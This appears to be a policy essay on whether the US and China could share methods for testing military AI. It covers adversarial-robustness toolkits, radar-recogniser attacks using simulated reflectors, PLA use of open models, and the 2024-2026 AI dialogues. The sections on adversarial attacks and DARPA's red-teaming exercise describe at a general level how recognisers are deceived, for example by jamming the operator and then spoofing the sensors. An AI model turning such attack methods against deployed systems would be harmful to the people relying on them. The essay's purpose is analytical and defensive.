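The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them, began as a way for academics to share code. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later paid for improvements and released the result to everyone, along with a virtual testbed and training materials (DARPA, 2021). By March 2024, DARPA had given some of the programme's tools to the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO (DefenseScoop, 2024). The CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024)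 includes the toolbox and the testbed in its list of test tools and marks both as existing open-source software.

IBM has also adapted part of the toolbox for military testers. IBM's *Introduction to HEART* describes this version as ready for operations and tailored to the Department of Defense. It is still public, and IBM's *Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART)* gives a single command for installing it. A Chinese tester could therefore use much the same software as an American one, though there is no public evidence that any has.

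### A defence for radar target recognition

The evidence of military use is better for adversarial training, a civilian method for making image recognisers harder to fool. In the best-known version, published by Aleksander Madry and colleagues in 2018, a program looks for the small change to each training image that most increases the model's error. The developers then train the model on the altered image with the correct label.

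*Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) applied this defence to synthetic aperture radar, which makes images from radio echoes. The researchers work at China's National University of Defense Technology, a military institution. They used attack code that others had posted online and MSTAR, a public American collection of radar images of military vehicles.

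The researchers simulated attaching reflectors to a vehicle where they would most confuse the recogniser. The table shows how often one recogniser still identified the vehicle correctly.

| Simulated reflectors | No defence | Civilian defence | Radar-specific defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 96.5% | 97.4% |
| One | 39.6% | 39.3% | 80.8% |
| Two | 17.6% | 19.3% | 62.5% |
| Three | 8.1% | 10.9% | 46.3% |

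The civilian defence raised accuracy from 41.9 to 86.5 per cent under the attack it was designed for, in which someone alters the pixels of the finished image, but it did almost nothing against reflectors. Peng and colleagues kept the training procedure and replaced the pixel changes with a model of how real objects scatter radar waves. The procedure came from civilian research, but they needed to understand radar to make it useful against reflectors. Their version was weak against pixel changes, with an accuracy of only 13.4 per cent.

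Two years later, *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2024), by researchers from the University of Southern California and the US Army Research Laboratory, cited the Chinese paper as an example of a realistic attack. The researchers tested a detector against a similar attack that they had helped to develop. Their detector used Bayesian neural networks, another civilian method. A Bayesian network has a range of plausible values for each parameter, rather than a single fixed value. It classifies the same image several times with different values, and a certain kind of disagreement among the results means the image is probably unlike anything in the training data.

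The detector caught between 81 and 92 per cent of the altered images and wrongly flagged up to 20 per cent of the normal ones. Half the test images were altered. If only one in 100 were altered in service, about 96 per cent of alarms would be false at the 20 per cent rate. The paper is approved for unlimited public release, so Chinese engineers can build on it too.

Both teams altered the images on a computer, and neither paper reports a trial on a weapon in service. The papers are good evidence that military laboratories learn from open research, including each other's, but not that any weapon has become safer.

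### What citations and co-authorship can show

A citation shows that a researcher knew of a paper, but it doesn't show that anyone reproduced the method or put it into a weapon. Citation counts also miss methods that engineers use without credit. ETO leaves out secret research and articles published only in Chinese, where Chinese military test methods would most likely appear. The radar paper is stronger evidence than a citation count because it describes experiments and identifies the code used in them.

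Co-authorship is evidence of closer contact. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers and has stayed first. But a large majority of the American papers had no foreign co-author.

These figures don't show how many of the Chinese co-authors had military links. Rivals can read a published paper whoever wrote it, so co-authorship mainly adds tacit knowledge, such as which experiments failed and why. Publication data can't show whether a Chinese co-author then passes that knowledge to a military laboratory.

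### Open models in the Chinese armed forces

Military use of open models is easier to document than military use of safety methods. The Japan Times (2024) reported that six Chinese researchers had used an early version of Meta's Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and supporting operational decisions. The researchers came from three institutions, two of which belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body.

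Some of the techniques that Chinese defence researchers use on language models came partly from work on AI safety. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, reports that they trained models on human feedback to perform better in simulated military exercises. In another simulation, researchers from AVIC, a state aerospace company, combined Llama 2 with a system that learned air-combat jamming by trial and error, which raised the system's score by about 25 to 31 per cent. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Cheung calls such terms "paper tigers" because they are hard to enforce.

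The PLA can also use Chinese models. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* judges that the PLA's intelligence work very likely uses both foreign and domestic ones. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period requesting tools based on DeepSeek's models. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a March 2025 notice for a cyberwarfare training system that had to work with DeepSeek. Reuters could not verify all the tenders in the DeepSeek study, according to the Taipei Times (2025), and a tender only shows what a unit wanted to buy.

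Downloading a model doesn't show that it will work. Chinese defence institutes found that DeepSeek's results were hard to reproduce when networks were under stress, and that some tests used too few samples to be statistically convincing. A compact version sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Cheung and Lau report that even institutions that favour using DeepSeek want its claimed benefits verified to military standards first. Free models may therefore increase the PLA's need for test methods.

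### What civilian research leaves out

In March 2025 a DARPA programme manager told potential contractors that most academic work ignored both the attacks an enemy could physically carry out and the full system around the AI model. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, added that nobody had combined physical deception, attacks on AI, hacking and electronic warfare as realistic testing required.

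In a planned drone exercise, testers would first use electronic warfare to cut off the human operator, forcing the drone to rely on its own AI. They would then manipulate what the drone's sensors detected to mislead the AI. A laboratory test of the recogniser alone would miss this problem, because the drone depends so heavily on the recogniser only after the jamming starts.

DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* warns that common tests, even of a single model, often use simple measures that may have little to do with security. Going by the radar results, for example, a tester who checked the civilian defence only against pixel changes would have seen accuracy double and might have approved a recogniser that one reflector could usually fool.

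Civilian papers also include little about crews. Ye and colleagues' method highlights the suspicious parts of each radar image for a human analyst, but they measured how many reflectors the highlights covered and did not test whether analysts made better decisions. A navy would still have to teach its crews when to believe an alarm that is usually false, and decide whether an alarm should stop a weapon from firing or only prompt a second look.

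People learn much of how to evaluate AI defences by testing real systems and making mistakes. DARPA's public collection is meant to provide some of that experience through Google's "test dummies", defences with known flaws that readers can practise evaluating. DARPA says developers often expect a defence to work against many attacks, then find that it fails after a small change. The exercise teaches useful habits, but it doesn't teach how a particular radar behaves in heavy rain.

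So governments could still share plenty in principle, but they may not have all of it yet. Bastian said in the presentation that the Pentagon had no proper testing ground for AI red teams and no guidelines for certifying them. DARPA was seeking contractors, so it had a reason to emphasise these gaps. It planned two nine-month exercises, one with a ground vehicle and one with a drone. It also set up barriers within the programme for classified and controlled information, so a rival is unlikely to see the most useful results.

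### Public good or subsidy?

Supporters of openness see published safety research as a public good. Bruce Draper, who ran DARPA's robustness programme, compared it to cryptography, which has improved because researchers let outsiders attack their designs. He said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* that the aim was to help developers, including the military, build systems "that are defended". A utility company and two rival navies can all use the same public tools, and each may find faults that the others missed.

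Publication can spread both safety methods and concern about safety. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examined more than 60 mainland Chinese media sources that discussed four Western essays. The summaries were often urgent and credible, though many avoided sensitive subjects such as competition with the United States. Officials may read these articles, but the study doesn't show any effect on weapons.

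Critics argue that openness helps a rival's armed forces. Cheung argues that Llama has helped improve China's defence capabilities and wants stronger oversight of open models. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) criticises international discussions of AI governance for paying too little attention to military uses of such models.

The public examples give the critics some support. Chinese military researchers have used open work to build recognition systems that resist decoys and language models that perform better in military simulations, and both could make weapons more effective. None of these examples involves a method that mainly restrains a weapon, such as an abort function. But militaries have little reason to publish papers about adopting such methods, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that they ignore them.

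Restricting research would also cut off useful work from China. ETO found that 18 per cent of the most-cited AI safety articles had Chinese-affiliated authors and 44 per cent had American-affiliated authors. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019), from Tsinghua University, compares attacks and defences, and anyone can use the comparison. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, reviewed papers with substantial Chinese authorship up to May 2024. It judged Chinese robustness research strong but found less work on interpreting the most advanced models.

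Governments and universities already restrict some contacts. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* describes national guidance for academics that covers how people might misuse their results, whether a foreign partner has military links, and whether sanctions or export controls apply. It adds that few of these checks consider the specific technology. A check based only on a partner's employer would treat a paper on reporting accidents much like one on defeating decoys.

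Recent American policy has been mixed. Congress extended its limit on funding researchers with certain foreign ties, while the Commerce Department moved to drop its export rule for closed models. Companies can restrict access without a new law by keeping their models' parameters private, as the leading American developers mostly do.

The close ties between civilian and military research in China make it harder to design narrow restrictions. Kot (2025) argues in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* that these ties are one reason the United States moved from controls on particular military users towards restrictions on the whole country. Kot's thesis is about exports and rests on a single case, but the same difficulty applies to research. If an American university can't tell whether a collaborator in Beijing also advises the PLA, it may avoid working with anyone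 in China.

New restrictions can't withdraw methods that are already public. They would also do less now to keep language models from the PLA, which can use Chinese ones. They could do more to protect unpublished tests of particular weapons. DARPA has made a similar distinction, releasing its general toolbox to the public but planning to keep parts of its battlefield red-teaming programme secret.

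## How receptive is China to cooperation on military AI safety?

China is willing to discuss AI risks with the United States and to declare that humans must stay in control, and some of its experts would also discuss testing. But there is no public sign that its government or armed forces want to exchange methods for testing military AI. The clearest official reference to testing in the 2026 talks came from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was talking about testing advanced models before their release, not weapons.

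### The official record

In a 2021 paper on regulating military uses of AI, China said it wanted all countries, especially the major powers, to develop and use military AI prudently and responsibly. Qi Haotian, a security scholar at Peking University, summarises this position in Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). China has also pressed for rules under the United Nations. In 2025 its foreign ministry called for a risk-based testing system, so the general subject of testing is open to discussion.

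American and Chinese officials held the first meeting of an intergovernmental AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed AI's risks and international governance, but the talks then stalled. That November, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that nuclear weapons must always remain under human control. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, calls this a "clear red line", but it covers who decides to use nuclear weapons, and a government can follow it without testing any AI systems.

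AI stayed on the agenda after the change of American president. After Xi and Donald Trump met in Busan in 2025, both sides said they would pursue cooperation on AI. In Beijing in May 2026 they agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, and in Washington that September they announced that they had established one, along with a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments have started an AI dialogue three times in less than two and a half years.

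### Two versions of each agreement

The September texts differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, whereas China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to use the new name (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but Chinese officials don't seem to have adopted it. In November, Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the next summit used the Chinese for "super intelligence" in Trump's remarks and "artificial intelligence" in Xi's (Yang and Wang, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, 2026).

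The differences mattered more when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

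These are different promises. Firing on a coastguard ship from a patrol boat is a military decision, but few people would call it a major operation, so only the broad version covers this accident, one of those that most worry analysts. The word "involved" is just as vague. If it means that a human has to approve every shot, the broad version rules out the automatic guns that American warships have carried for decades, but if a human only has to switch the gun on, it rules out very little.

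The Chinese account is vaguer still. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions. Bessent's account may still be accurate, since governments often leave things out of their summaries. But a Chinese officer who read only the Chinese text would not know that the leaders had agreed on anything about weapons. Neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

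| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | On "super intelligence", with the next exchange "by November" | On AI, with the next exchange "in November" |
| Incident channel (September) | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control (November) | Humans involved in military decisions, or at least in major operations | AI always under human control, with no mention of the military |
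| Testing (November) | Bessent expects to exchange best practices for testing advanced models | Nothing in Xinhua's reports of the summit |

It isn't clear whether the promised November exchange took place. Both governments called it the "next" exchange because their officials had already discussed AI during trade talks in September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the September talks as candid and constructive. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible authorities, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as due that month. Either government could count the AI discussion in Shenzhen as the exchange, but neither appears to have published an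 agenda or a result.

### Is testing on the agenda?

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that, besides the incident channel, he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before companies release them and how they ensure that people stay in charge (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A procedure for testing a general-purpose model could help a military that builds planning tools on such models, but it would be much less useful for checking whether a boat holds fire.

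Chinese commentary has concentrated on incidents. People close to the Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, that time had been short in September and that the details would have to wait for November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* proposes three subjects for that meeting: agreeing on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control; settling which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that doesn't report; and bringing more countries into the discussion.

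None of the three is a test method, but the argument for the second is close to the argument for sharing failure data. According to the commentary, nobody can learn how the risks develop without a collection of cases, which can't exist without reports. The second also goes beyond what the governments have agreed to. In September, Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

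Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. That is closer to testing, but it again concerns developers rather than armed forces.

The choice of negotiators helps explain why the talks leave out weapons. Bessent runs the Treasury and worked on the incident channel during the pre-summit talks, while China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue. Neither ministry tests weapons, so their officials can agree that testing is important, but they aren't responsible for the test procedures and couldn't judge whether the other side's were any good.

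### What Chinese experts recommend

Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) hosts the Chinese side of the longest-running unofficial talks on military AI safety. CISS and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds since October 2019 and produced project reports and three reports on AI terminology. The talks have continued through two changes of American president and several rounds of chip controls. CISS also does research for Chinese ministries, including those for foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance, so its experts are unlikely to publish proposals that the government strongly opposes. CISS names no military body among these clients, so its experts' views are weaker evidence of what the People's Liberation Army wants.

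The experts disagree about how far cooperation should go. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, wants the two countries to support "joint discussions on AI evaluation and safety testing" and to explore confidence-building measures for military AI. Xiao lists these proposals separately, and the one on testing isn't about weapons. Xiao is mostly worried about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons but, like American proponents of sharing, argues for talks because governments may mistake a malfunction for an attack.

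Sun is more cautious about military cooperation. He advises deepening the principles the two sides already share "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation". He argues that nuclear weapons and other strategic systems are too sensitive for much openness, and that neither side could easily verify what the other told it. He sees more room for joint work on civilian risks, such as losing control of advanced models.

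Sun's caution creates a difficulty for any donor, because the shared interest in avoiding accidents is strongest for nuclear systems, which are also the most secret. He does, however, propose breaking nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios down into their separate steps of deployment and decision and identifying the risks at each, which offers a partial way around this. This is hazard analysis, although Sun presents it as a way to deepen a political principle. For early warning, experts might consider a sensor that registers heat, software that classifies it as a missile, an officer who checks the classification, and a leader who has ten minutes to respond. They could ask what would happen if the software were wrong and the officer trusted it, without either side describing its real satellites.

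Qi comes closest to endorsing the exchange of military test methods. He proposes hotlines first, then "perhaps even, in the future, limited and localized sharing of testing and validation practices", along with information about the safety of algorithms.

Qi's purpose also differs from that of Danzig and other American proponents, who wanted to help rivals prevent accidents. For them, the exchange succeeds if the rival's systems become more reliable. Qi wants "limited two-way transparency" to reduce the risk of a serious misjudgment. For him, the exchange could succeed even if neither side changed how it tests, provided that each better understood what the other's systems might do. He is asking for a swap between equals, which an American offer of help to a backward recipient would not provide. Such a swap might not give Washington what it needs, however, because the Chinese navy could explain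 its tests without improving them, which would make its boats easier to understand but no safer.

Qi takes this position because he is pessimistic about the competition. He describes a spiral in which each side's new deployments push the other to catch up, until both "win the race but lose security". He considers it worse than an ordinary security dilemma, in which states arm to protect what they have, because both countries also hope the technology will change the balance in their favour. He also doubts that recognising a common danger is enough to overcome suspicion.

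His most practical advice in the chapter is about the incident channel. He says officials should use it to establish whether an AI anomaly is real, confined to one place, faked or spreading, and not to settle blame or solve the whole crisis. They should send a short form giving the time, the sector affected, how confident they are about who was responsible, any signs of deception and what they have done to contain the problem.

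If a Chinese patrol boat left its permitted area, Beijing could use such a form to tell Washington within minutes that it had lost control of one boat at about 2 a.m., had seen no sign of an intruder and had recalled the others. That might prevent a battle. But the form has no space to explain why the boat left, so it wouldn't help an American engineer look for the same fault. The two sides would need a second, slower report for that.

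Another contributor, Dong Ting, uses the history of the Moscow hotline to show what a channel can achieve. During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's messages to Kennedy took almost 12 hours to receive and decode. The two governments agreed to set up a direct link in June 1963 and used it during wars in 1967, 1971 and 1973. It settled none of their disputes, but Dong argues that it gave leaders a few hours to avoid irreversible decisions. Dong is writing about faked videos, which often leave a few hours to respond. An exchange between automated cyber defences may leave only minutes, and a channel can't extend that time.

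### What Chinese military specialists want

Chinese military researchers have worked on making AI reliable, for example by protecting a radar recogniser from deception. This work doesn't show that China wants American help, because a military can take testing seriously and still prefer to do it alone.

China has previously asked the United States for nuclear locks, which is good evidence that its institutions can be interested in a rival's safety technology. Washington's refusals, and the accusations of spying that followed, may have discouraged them from asking again. Chinese experts have since helped write the 22 model practices for testing military AI, but as individuals in unofficial talks.

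### Reasons for interest

The Chinese Communist Party has always insisted on controlling the armed forces, so a weapon that acts without orders is a political problem for it as well as a technical one. Qi warns that human commanders could lose control of a battlefield run at machine speed, or that it could "seduce" them into escalating. This concern probably makes the party receptive to authenticated orders, abort functions and logs that show who did what. But the PLA has good reason to develop these safeguards itself, and wanting control over its own forces doesn't give China a reason to explain the safeguards to the Americans.

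Fear of accidents is a better reason to talk, because the danger depends partly on how the other side reacts. Even if China tests its boats thoroughly, an American commander could still misread a malfunction. Qi and Xiao both make versions of this argument, which is the one most likely to persuade Chinese officials to share some information about their systems.

Status is the easiest motive to satisfy. Sun denies that the two countries should form a "G2" to run the world's affairs, but he presents joint work on AI as a duty that comes with their technological and industrial strength. Talks of this kind treat China as an equal, so Beijing gains status from holding them, whatever they produce. A government that wanted only status could therefore stop at summits and declarations.

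### Reasons for reluctance

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle. China's secrecy laws make its testers wary of talking. The PLA also publishes less about its methods than the Pentagon does, so in an equal exchange it would have to reveal more unpublished information than the Pentagon would.

Ambiguity can also protect the weaker side. Qi explains that AI may make it easier for the stronger power to find the other's nuclear forces, and that a country which doubts its forces would survive may feel it has to use them or lose them. A hypothetical example shows how much a small leak could matter. Suppose China has 20 mobile missile launchers, and software that decides when and where to move them. American planners think they could find and destroy each launcher with a probability of 90 per cent, independently of the others. Their chance of destroying all 20 is then

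0.9²⁰ = 12 per cent

Now suppose a Chinese report on a fault in the software helps the Americans predict the launchers' movements, and the probability for each rises to 97 per cent. The chance of destroying all 20 becomes

0.97²⁰ = 54 per cent

An attack that would almost certainly have left China able to retaliate now has a better than even chance of disarming it. A Chinese planner could refuse to hand over the report even without believing these particular numbers. The same reasoning applies to anything that helps the Americans find launchers, but it is much weaker for a procedure that tests whether a boat stops when ordered.

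Chinese officials also have reason to suspect that Americans would use an exchange to gather intelligence. Every incident report China shared would reveal where it uses AI and how that AI fails. American officials have the same worry about China. Testers need these details, but each side may take the other's requests for them as proof of bad intentions.

US chip controls give China a further political grievance. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in overseas data centres. The same day, a reporter asked Mao about a US agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, and Mao replied that AI belonged to all humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive groups (Zeng, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). Xiao also complains that Washington increasingly treats AI as a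 matter of national security, and asks for a change of mindset.

The chip dispute hasn't stopped the leaders from talking. In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety even though disagreements over chips and export controls remained (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The controls may do more damage to cooperation among engineers. A Chinese engineer who can't buy the best American chips has reason to think Washington wants Chinese AI to be weaker, and will find it hard to believe that Washington also wants Chinese weapons to work as intended.

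### The sceptics' case

Sceptics in the United States suspect that Beijing uses such talks to acquire technology, as the Cox committee alleged about exchanges between nuclear laboratories. With military AI, the equivalent risk is that Chinese testers learn how to build better weapons from discussions about safety.

Another suspicion is that China wants to slow its rival down. At the September summit Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump said he wanted to preserve the American lead. If the United States is ahead, a limit that binds both countries equally would hurt it more, so China might well favour limits whether or not it cared about safety. This is a reasonable objection to a treaty that restricts deployment, but a weak one to exchanging test methods, which would leave both countries free to deploy whatever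 they liked.

The talks raise fears of spying, but Americans learn from them too. Jack Shanahan, who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, found that written definitions cleared up a misunderstanding about what each side meant by "autonomous weapons". In the 1990s, Siegfried Hecker and his colleagues were able to warn Washington about the safety of Chinese warheads.

People who take part in such talks tend to think them worthwhile, and Chinese participants may only repeat what their government wants Americans to hear. Even so, sceptics should count what the United States learns as well as what it gives away. The United States knows very little about how China tests its military AI, so even a modest answer could be valuable. To get one, it needs to keep testers in the talks, because trade officials and diplomats are less likely to recognise a test method when they hear it, though they are also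 less likely to give one away.

### How to recognise real interest

China's requests are better evidence of its motives than its declarations about human control, which are weak evidence because a government would make them for almost any reason. Each motive that supporters and sceptics of cooperation attribute to Beijing should lead it to ask for different things and lose interest in others.

| If Beijing mainly wants | It would ask for | It would care little about |
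|---|---|---|
| Fewer accidents | Test procedures and the causes of past failures | Another joint declaration |
| American technology | Software, models and sensor data | Written procedures that contain none of these |
| Slower American deployment | Limits on what both sides may field | Test methods that limit nobody |
| Status | Summits, and equal billing in the communiqué | Unpublicised meetings between engineers |

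Beijing could have several of these aims at once, and its ministries and armed forces may disagree. A written procedure could also attract a military that wants better weapons. Still, if Chinese delegates kept attending dull, unpublicised meetings on how to test a boat's off switch, a wish for status or for limits on American weapons would not easily explain it.

Specific questions would be especially good evidence of receptiveness, because the asker has to reveal a possible weakness. A navy that asks how to test whether its boats still obey an order to stop when their radio is jammed suggests that it isn't sure they do. Similarly, when China asked for coded locks, the Americans learned that it saw a gap in its own controls.

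It would also be a sign of receptiveness if China sent officers who decide whether a weapon is ready for service, with written permission to discuss named subjects, because it would have had to accept some risk and do some internal work first. Beijing gives up almost nothing if it uses the planned channel to report a boat that American satellites have already seen adrift. Reporting a near miss that the Americans knew nothing about would be much stronger evidence, particularly if Beijing explained the cause within a few months.

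China's past behaviour raises the most doubt about what it would do in a crisis. It cancelled military talks in 2022 because of tensions over Taiwan and refused American calls about the balloon in 2023, and in Shenzhen Xi again warned Trump to avoid "major disruptions" over the island. The two armed forces could test the new channel before the next dispute by agreeing to place calls at random times, including at night and during holidays, and recording how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to say that a boat is out of control.
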